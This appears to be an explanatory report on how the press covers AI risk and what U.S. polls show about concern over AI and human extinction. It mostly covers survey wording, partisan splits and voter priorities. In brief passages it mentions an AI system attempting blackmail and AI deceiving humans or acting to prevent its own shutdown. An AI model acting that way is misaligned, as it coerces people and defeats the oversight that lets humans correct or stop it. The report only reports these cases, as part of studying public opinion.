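*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), the best-known British study, covers eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to companies' products, announcements or initiatives. People from industry made up 33% of the individual sources, almost twice the share from universities. Coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do and gave little attention to how governments might respond.

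Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that the Canadian press covered AI more as business news than as science and quoted very few critics. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies from various countries. Most of the studies found that coverage of AI was growing, judged AI positively and emphasized economics. Most of this research predates the boom in chatbots.

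The newest count comes from the media-monitoring company CARMA, which writes for public relations professionals. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analyzed 6,006 articles that leading outlets in 45 markets published from January to June 2026. Chief executives made up 30% of the leading commentators and other senior executives 25%. Regulators made up 22% and academics 14%. (The report's summary says chief executives were "almost half", which doesn't match its own chart.)

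In both studies, people from business easily outnumber academics. But the studies counted different groups, so the difference between 33% and 55% doesn't show that industry's share grew over eight years. The British researchers counted every distinct person that six outlets quoted, while CARMA classified the most prominent commentators worldwide, including executives of companies that only use AI.

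Quoting executives seems to make coverage more positive. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three prominent U.S. dailies, found that the tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. Sanchis found that articles featuring chief executives were the most positive, and those featuring journalists as commentators the most negative. So although some AI company leaders talk about extinction, warnings can't be most of what the press quotes executives saying.

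Amodei became much more visible in 2026. Anthropic's share of all mentions of AI companies rose from 4% to 17%, second only to OpenAI's. Sanchis attributes the rise mainly to the company's public fights with the U.S. government over export controls and military AI, so many readers probably learned of Amodei through coverage of his dispute with the Pentagon.

### More coverage and a harsher tone

Online coverage of AI rose sharply in January and February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* puts AI at only about 0.9% of *The New York Times*' output, though the share is growing. The dominant frame worldwide was what the study calls "techno-capitalist", which roughly means treating AI as a matter of technology and markets. Risk and ethics were secondary.

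Several studies found caution or uncertainty, not just hype, in press coverage of the new chatbots. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found plenty of fascination with ChatGPT, but also tension and uncertainty. They called the recurring theme "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that AI is coming whatever anyone does and nobody knows quite what it will bring. *Disappointment or hype?* found that the three U.S. dailies were cautious overall and focused more on present uses than on speculation about the future.

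The tone of coverage depends a lot on the subject. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 items about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024, including news articles, research press releases and posts on YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The items were generally positive and became more so over time. When they mentioned a risk at all, it was usually that the chatbot might give wrong information.

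AI coverage across all subjects has since become more negative. In Sanchis's count, the positive share fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while the negative share rose from 13% to 28%. Lawsuits, faked images, job losses, cybercrime and the use of AI in war drove most of the increase in negative coverage. Stories on these subjects can be reported without mentioning the argument that AI might permanently escape human control.

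### How much of it concerns catastrophe

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* provides the most direct estimate. Of the 42,853 articles in its sample, 16,312 reported some harm or risk from AI, and 7.2% of those raised an existential one. This category includes human extinction, misaligned AI, and wars resulting from a loss of control over AI systems. The table gives the paper's percentages, followed by the same articles as a share of all 42,853.

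| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, loss of creativity | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, toxic speech | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
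| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

An article can report several types of risk, so the shares add up to more than 100%. About one in 36 articles in the sample mentioned existential risk. Among articles reporting harm, the share that mentioned it was somewhat higher in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%), but the gap is small enough that errors in machine coding could account for some of it.

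The choice of risk categories can change the result. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries over the same period but uses a different list of risks. In the United States, 20.0% of the articles that reported harm fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This category includes both chatbots with weak guardrails and the end of humanity, so the figure does not show how much coverage either received. Left-leaning sites wrote mostly about the guardrails, while right-leaning sites focused on extinction and loss of control.

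Misuse appeared in 31.1% of the American articles and in 43.1% of those from right-leaning outlets. Much of the concern in right-leaning outlets was that the government would make AI "woke" or use it to suppress conservative opinions. Left-leaning outlets worried about far-right conspiracy theories, and very few of their articles mentioned AI advising terrorists on biological weapons. The misuse that AI company leaders warn about is therefore a small part of the misuse that the news covers.

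Smaller studies can easily miss existential risk. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, sorted 300 randomly chosen articles from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* into eight frames, such as "AI Boom vs. Bubble" and "Work and Automation". None of the frames seems to be about catastrophe. If the 2.8% figure held for these newspapers, the sample would contain only eight or nine articles on existential risk, probably too few for a frame of their own.

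By 2026 coverage had moved toward more immediate dangers. Sanchis found that AI operating without meaningful human oversight was the leading risk in 2025 coverage, but that cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026. CARMA also tracked the storyline "AI as an existential threat", which ranked below the top four: productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and the arms race with China. CARMA's data end in June 2026, just before the Hugging Face break-in and the Coxon resignation, so that storyline's share may well have been higher that autumn.

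### Television

Researchers have studied television far less than print. The available figures concern companies and products, and come mostly from searches of transcript archives. *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in May 2023, used one such archive to compare American channels. Stations began airing chatbot stories almost daily in early 2023. Business channels, led by CNBC, covered ChatGPT more than the cable news channels did, and CNN and Fox News covered it more than MSNBC. CNN and Fox looked at education and jobs. Fox also raised concerns about political bias, and one host called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon".

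By April 2024, OpenAI had largely dropped out of television coverage, according to the GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024). GDELT's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Holding Steady On Business TV News Channels* found that business channels were still covering ChatGPT, while mainstream channels rarely mentioned it. CNBC's stock-market show *Squawk on the Street* accounted for 11.6% of all mentions across six channels. The Americans who heard most about OpenAI on television at that point were therefore probably investors.

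These searches can't show how often television warns of catastrophe. They count a joke about homework that names ChatGPT but miss an interview with Hinton about extinction if nobody names the product. CJR's comparison also covers only cable and business channels, so it leaves out CBS, where Cooper interviewed Amodei.

Researchers could gather better evidence with existing tools. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes a free analyzer that lets anyone search more than 270,000 hours of cable news by transcript and by the faces on screen. A researcher could use it to count how often "AI" comes up near "extinction", and who is speaking. But no such count seems to have been published for the United States or any other country. Even Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that monitors conservative television, devoted its AI studies of summer 2026 to the fight over data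 centers.

### Repeating the companies or ignoring the danger

Nielsen complains that reporters too often take claims about AI "at face value". Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics program at Santa Clara University, told CJR that coverage tends to follow what the companies say their technology will do. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, blamed much of this on shrinking newsrooms that need clicks, since careful reporting takes time and money.

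The counts support part of this complaint. Executives are quoted often, and coverage is more positive when they are the only people quoted. But the counts don't show whether reporters check the executives' claims, because a coder records an industry source even if the rest of the article disputes what the executive said. To test the complaint properly, coders would have to record whether each claim comes with evidence or an independent opinion. *Disappointment or hype?* found caution in three elite newspapers, which is somewhat reassuring, but those are the newspapers that can best afford to check claims.

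CNN's media newsletter made nearly the opposite complaint when the extinction statement came out in May 2023. It described "a considerable lack of urgency" and compared newsrooms to those of early 2020, which followed the new virus but didn't treat it as serious until it had upended daily life. The low counts of existential risk fit this complaint, but whether they are too low depends on the size of the risk. One article in 36 is very few if Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is roughly right, but plenty if Jensen Huang is right. The newsletter was also complaining about prominence, and these studies count a front-page story the same as a brief item that hardly anyone reads.

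Others think the press overplays the danger. Nielsen cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that journalists' focus on extinction distracts people from present problems such as discrimination and the environmental cost of AI. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that dystopian depictions have far outweighed utopian ones. Nick Diakopoulos of Northwestern University told CJR that the public was getting a "Hollywood-ification" of AI.

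This is the weakest of the complaints as a claim about the amount of coverage. Diakopoulos later co-wrote both of the large studies of AI risks in the news. In the global study, discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0% of the articles reporting harm, nearly twice the share for existential risk. Weiss-Blatt has a better case on the environment, which got only about a quarter as much attention as extinction. The complaint may also be more accurate about headlines, which are all that many people read, than about articles. Nielsen mentions early research in which British headlines about generative AI swung between promising solutions to society's problems and warning of imminent danger.

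These complaints are more compatible than they look. A newspaper could print an executive's extinction warning without checking it, illustrate it with a picture of the Terminator, and then ignore the subject for a month. An extinction warning from Amodei is as much an industry claim as his hope that AI will cure most cancers. Reporters who took Nielsen's advice would ask for evidence for both, and might cover existential risk in more depth than they do now.

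Americans are split on whether what they hear about AI overstates or understates its importance. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 U.S. adults in June 2025 to think about everything they had heard or read about AI. Some 36% thought the descriptions were about right, 36% thought people had made AI a smaller deal than it really is, only 21% thought they had made it a bigger deal, and 5% had heard nothing. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that she felt as if she read 17 headlines about AI every day and had half expected people to feel saturated, so she found the results notable.

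The question covers advertisements, social media and conversations as well as the news, and it doesn't specify why AI might be a big deal. A teacher who thinks people underrate AI may be thinking of cheating, and an engineer may be thinking of new medicines. So the 36% who thought AI was being made too small a deal don't necessarily agree with CNN's newsletter about extinction. But the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that most Americans were tired of AI hype by mid-2025.

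## What surveys show about public concern

Pew Research Center has asked Americans once a year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The answers form the longest comparable record of how Americans feel about AI. According to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021.

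### Concern since 2021

The table gives the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
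| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came within eight months. According to the dates in Pew Research Center (2026), the December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT came out, and the next one ended on 6 August 2023. Between the two surveys, chatbots reached schools and offices, news coverage of AI surged, Hinton left Google and hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement. Any of these could have alarmed people, and a yearly survey can't separate their effects.

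From 2023 to 2026 the warnings became more frequent and more specific, but the overall share stayed between 50% and 52%. This is some evidence against the idea that each new warning makes the public more concerned. It is weak evidence about fear of extinction, though, because the question is about AI in daily life. Someone who was already concerned about her bank's chatbot in 2023 could have come to fear superintelligence since then without changing her answer.

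The steady average also hides opposite trends by age. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The younger group was the least worried age group in 2021 and is now more worried than the older one.

A change in wording could have affected the start of the series. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. The 2021 and 2022 results are only a point apart, so the change probably made little difference.

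Over the same period, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Gallup's results can differ from Pew's because Gallup asks people to judge AI's effects, while Pew asks how they feel about it. A bookkeeper who found ChatGPT useful in 2024 might have decided that AI does as much good as harm and still felt uneasy about it.

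In both series, the 2026 figure is almost the same as the 2023 figure, but young adults have become much more negative. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 36% a year earlier and 30% in 2023. The two organizations use separate panels of randomly recruited people, so this pattern is unlikely to result from chance in one sample.

Anger about AI has also grown. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Half of Americans called themselves worried about it. Using AI doesn't seem to remove that worry, since 48% of daily users were worried too.

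Much of this unease is probably about work. In June 2026, 71% of adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* notes that people worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, 62% of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 22% of those with a job were very or fairly worried about their own.

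### Five polls about the end of humanity

Some polls have asked directly about extinction, and their results vary widely. In August 2025, 16% of Americans told YouGov that AI was one of the three most likely causes of human extinction. Across the Western countries where YouGov asked this, the figure ranged from 9 to 16%. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters considered extinction from AI likely. In Yahoo/YouGov (2025), 53% of adults thought it very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity. In a Politico poll, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of this, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026). In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

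| Poll | Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 U.S. citizens | Choose up to three likeliest causes of extinction from a list | 16% chose AI |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity at some point? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
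| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will one day wipe out humanity could count as alarmed in two polls and not in three others, without changing her mind. She might leave AI off YouGov's list because she considers nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change more dangerous. She might tell The Argument that extinction by AI isn't likely, and choose "not very likely" for Yahoo, because a 10% chance isn't likely. But she might call the risk moderate when Politico's pollster asks how big it is, and tell Quinnipiac she is concerned, because a one-in-ten chance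 of everybody dying is appalling.

YouGov's list measures how AI compares with other dangers. Nuclear war came first, with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity could still find three likelier causes, and someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible could choose AI as the least unlikely cause. The 16% who chose AI could therefore be higher or lower than the share of people who think AI could kill everyone.

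**Concern and likelihood.** People can reasonably be very concerned about something they think improbable, which is why they buy fire insurance. Quinnipiac's wording also makes it easy to say yes, because it refers to "future" AI systems that "could potentially" "threaten" human survival, which is less than ending it. Roser reads the 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk. That's fair, since few people are concerned about what they consider impossible, but it doesn't mean that 73% expect a catastrophe.

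The reported level of concern depends on which answers are counted. In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. News reports rounded the 63% total to two-thirds. If they had counted only the top two answers, the headline would have been 37%, much closer to The Argument's 27%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gets to a majority only by including people who called the risk moderate, a weaker answer than "terrified" suggests.

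Yahoo's survey offered four answers on how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and none of them was "not sure". On the previous question, about whether AI would be good or bad for humanity overall, 13% had chosen "not sure" and 29% "equally positive and negative". Without a neutral or unsure option, these people had to pick a side or skip the question. "Somewhat likely" is a tempting choice for someone who has no idea, particularly when the time frame is "at some point in the future".

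The survey's other answers suggest that many people did treat "somewhat likely" as "who knows". Respondents rated the likelihood of five predictions, including that AI would destroy humanity. Some 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those figures total 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. It's just possible to believe both, but that seems an unusual combination for a quarter of the country. Stranger still, 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity but only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6% apparently expected the first but not the second.

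Middle options matter just as much in the general polls. When Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that answer and only 9% said it does more good. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in March 2026, and 34% said AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 55% said more harm. The questions differ in other ways, but many of the people who chose Gallup's middle answer would probably pick a side if they had to. Negative answers outnumber positive ones either way, as Roser shows with five surveys.

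Few people think about extinction day to day, so asking about it may create some of the concern a survey measures. In an early version of the question, YouGov asked 20,810 adults in 2023 how concerned they were, "if at all", that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people when YouGov asked about them, so part of the 46% may reflect a general willingness to be concerned about whatever a pollster brings up.

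YouGov has also asked about the end of the human race without naming AI. In *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause it. That is five points lower than the 2023 figure for AI, although the surveys were taken at different times. Logically it should be at least as high, because AI is a technology. The likely reason for the gap is that "AI", unlike "a technology", makes people think of a specific danger.

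A condition in the question can also increase the concern people report. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People would probably answer similarly about many everyday technologies, such as elevators. The result shows that people want safeguards, but not whether they expect companies to build AI without them.

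YouGov recruits respondents from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and weights the answers to match the population. Some people on such panels answer carelessly or as a joke. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. On YouGov's list of possible causes of extinction, 3% of respondents, and 6% of those under 30, chose a zombie apocalypse, which gives a rough measure of such answers. They could therefore add a few points to an extinction figure. They can't explain the high figures in general, because the highest of the five comes from Quinnipiac, which calls randomly generated phone numbers.

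Timing doesn't fully explain the differences between the polls. The two polls from September 2026, taken after Coxon's resignation, have the highest figures, but their questions were also the easiest to say yes to. The Argument's poll, taken seven months after Yahoo's, found about half as many people who thought AI likely to end humanity. Unless concern fell sharply over the winter, most of that gap must come from something else, such as the missing "not sure" option, the other predictions on Yahoo's list, or the difference between registered voters and all adults.

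Nobody can divide the gap between those causes from the published results. Pollsters could find out by giving two versions of the question to randomly chosen halves of the same sample. Yahoo/YouGov did this in the very same survey, but for a question about demolishing the East Wing of the White House. (A quotation from Trump made hardly any difference.)

The polls' strongest answers are more consistent than their headlines. In Yahoo's poll, 20% called the destruction of humanity very likely, and in Politico's, 17% called it almost certain. So perhaps one American in five is convinced that AI will destroy humanity, or at least says so. A larger group, probably a majority, thinks it could happen without necessarily expecting it. The polls differ mostly in how they count this group, and any single figure for how many Americans "believe in" extinction by AI depends on whether to include it, which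 readers have to decide for themselves.

### How fast, and who should control it

Americans give clearer answers about the speed of AI development. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% chose the middle answer, that the pace was about right.

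Support for stopping AI development depends on whether the poll also offers slowing it down as an option. When Politico offered two positions, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue for the sake of the benefits. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Some of Politico's 48% would presumably have chosen slowing down if they could. Others may have wanted a pause because they were satisfied with existing AI rather than worried about its risks.

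People also support regulation when the question mentions a downside. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted to make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. But a slowdown isn't much of a downside for people who already think AI is moving too fast. A question that mentioned higher prices, or China developing the technology first, would be a harder test of their support.

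AP-NORC's respondents rated competition with China as a separate item. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 80% thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could rate everything as important, so they did not have to choose between safety and winning a race with China. But the ratings make it harder to argue that most Americans see that race as the main point of AI policy.

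Losing "human control" could mean a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, or an insurance company that lets software reject a claim. Quinnipiac came closer to distinguishing misuse from loss of control. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Although misuse worried more people, a third is a large share for a danger that Hinton was still explaining to television audiences in 2023.

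In polls from the summer of 2026, before the resignation, most people wanted more government action. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

### Democrats and Republicans

Americans' concern about AI used to differ very little by party. The gap has since grown, and now extends to the fear of human extinction, though AI is still less divisive than many subjects. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals therefore account for much of any overall increase.

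| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, in Roser) | 56% | 49% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, in The Express Tribune) | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 53% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov) | 12% | 18% |

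The obvious explanation is Trump, who has promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed the warnings about extinction. Voters often take their cue from politicians they support and react against those they dislike. The Rutgers figures from late 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, fit this explanation, with 56% of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. But many other things changed between 2024 and 2026, and surveys like these can't show that Trump caused the shift.

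The last row of the table reverses the usual order, partly because respondents could pick only three choices. Among Democrats, 56% picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. A Democrat was therefore more likely to have no choice left for AI than a Republican with the same view of it.

Republicans and Democrats differed more on the speed and regulation of AI than in how they felt about it, but majorities of both parties agreed on both speed and regulation. In Politico's poll, however, a pause had majority support only among Harris voters, 58% of whom wanted one, against 28% who wanted to continue. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

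Age differences are less consistent than party differences. In Pew's series, people over 65 are the most concerned about AI in daily life. But they were the least likely age group to choose AI from YouGov's list of causes of extinction, at 11%, compared with 21% of adults under 30. YouGov's age groups are small, so the exact gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, older people are mostly uneasy about something other than extinction, perhaps scams or having to deal with machines instead of people.

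### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,000 adults in 30 countries, people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia were more nervous about AI and less excited about it than people in the largest EU economies, according to *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025). A survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries found a similar divide. *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* (Social Europe) reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of people in the seven continental European countries.

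GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of many surveys, found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans and Britons. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, richer and more urban than the population as a whole, which could exaggerate the contrast, particularly with India.

Booth notes that the differences between countries seem to correlate with how much people trust their governments to regulate AI. This is plausible, because a dangerous technology is less frightening if someone competent is in charge of it, but other explanations would also fit. The best-known warnings come from people who give interviews in English, mostly to American and British programmes, so viewers in Lyon or Milan may hear fewer of them. Ipsos asked how nervous people were, not where they had heard about AI, so its data can't distinguish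 between these explanations.

None of these comparisons shows how many people outside the United States fear extinction in particular. YouGov's list of causes of extinction is the closest thing to a common measure, and it covers only Western countries. The United States was at the top of the range, with 16% choosing AI as the likeliest cause. The other 84% thought something else was likelier or didn't know.

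## What people know about the warnings and how much priority they give them

Most people might never hear a warning that AI could cause human extinction, or they might hear it, partly believe it and still vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices. More airtime would help with the first problem but might do very little about the second. There is much better evidence on how much priority people give AI risk than on whether they have heard the warnings, because pollsters constantly ask Americans which issues matter to them but rarely seem to ask whether they know what Hinton or Amodei said.

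### Who has heard the warnings

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that by February 2026, 96% of U.S. adults had heard or read at least a little about AI. The share who had heard a lot rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025 and was nearly unchanged at 48% in 2026. But people can hear a lot about AI, for example from their bank or their children's school, without hearing about the risk of extinction.

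A direct test would ask people whether the heads of AI companies have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and include a few invented warnings to catch respondents who say yes to everything. Such surveys seem to be rare, and even large surveys about superintelligence are recent. The Future of Life Institute says its autumn 2025 poll, reported in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, is the first large public poll it knows of on American attitudes to developing such systems.

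That poll couldn't show how many people had already heard of superintelligence, because it explained the idea first. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's report, all 2,000 respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" before giving their opinions, and were told that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it and that critics warn of "extreme risks".

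Surveys of related knowledge give a rough idea of how many people have heard the warnings. YouGov (2026) found in April that 34% of Americans could correctly identify the term "LLM", short for large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Even among daily users of AI, only 41% could. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025, found that 46.6% agreed they had heard people say AI can "hallucinate", meaning make things up, while 53.3% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real. So more people can know a fault from experience than from hearing about it. But jargon is easier to miss than a prediction that everyone will die, so these figures may underestimate how many people have heard about extinction.

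People have only patchy knowledge of the facts behind warnings about loss of control. When Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do, just under half correctly judged whether it can deceive humans, and even fewer whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. The fieldwork ended six weeks before *60 Minutes* reported Claude's attempt at blackmail. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and about a third disagreed. Some of those who agreed may only have meant that a chatbot waits for a prompt. But anyone who took the statement literally could easily imagine people misusing AI and would find it very hard to imagine them losing control of it.

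Many people got the idea of hostile machines from films. Eileen Yam of Pew told Wiblin that a notable share of written answers about AI's risks mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She couldn't remember a feature film that portrayed smartphones as sinister. When Pew asked people what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, chatbots were the most common answer, and 8% named robots or science fiction (Pew Research Center, *What do Americans think AI is*, 2026).

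Awareness of the warnings is hard to define. A man who saw *The Terminator* in 1984 has been familiar for forty years with the idea that machines might turn on us. But he may not know that some of the people building AI think so too, which is most of what is new in the warnings. A survey that asked only whether he had heard that AI could destroy humanity would count him as informed.

Audience figures don't show how many Americans know about the warnings either. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had drawn over 110 million views on X by 9 September 2026, according to Axios. But one person can account for several views, many of X's users live outside the United States, and many people scroll past a post without reading it.

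### 27% and 6%

The best evidence on priority comes from the poll by The Argument, an American magazine, in which 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. Jain reports that only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. The headline's claim that these people "don't care" is too harsh, because respondents could choose only two issues, and a voter whose rent and health insurance have both gone up could choose those.

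Voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction seem to have been barely more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority. In the sample, 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI among their top issues, so only about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely, compared with 5 or 6% of all the other voters. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, and 2% of the sample is only about 60 people.

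This also means that about two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction was likely. Some may have thought a small chance of extinction was enough reason to rank AI highly. Others presumably cared about AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills or their children's homework.

AI scored much higher in polls closer to the election. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collects several of them, including an AP-NORC survey in which 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 6% in June. The format of the question probably explains more of this difference than anything that happened over the summer, including the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, though AI may well have become somewhat more important to voters too. AP-NORC's respondents could name many issues. The five results that EconoTimes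 lists add up to 337%, so the average respondent chose more than three of those five.

Politicians' staff thought voters didn't care much. In Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (April 2026), senior congressional staffers picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters.

| Survey | Date in 2026 | Who answered | What they chose | AI's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
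| Punchbowl News | April | Senior congressional staff | Voters' likely top three issues | 6% (AI and data centers) | Cost of living, 93% |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Their own top two issues | 6% | AI extinction likely, 27% |
| Gallup, in EconoTimes | 1–19 October | Registered voters | Issues "extremely important" to their vote | 30% (building data centers) | Iran, 47% |
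| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | 8–12 October | 1,119 adults | Issues among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |

Other polls found similar priorities. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Associated Press, 2026) found that voters of both parties wanted that focus.

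An open question is a harder test than a list, because a list reminds people of issues they might not have thought of. In July, Pew asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Economic issues were top of mind (Pew Research Center, *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, 2026).

### Why people who expect disaster vote on other things

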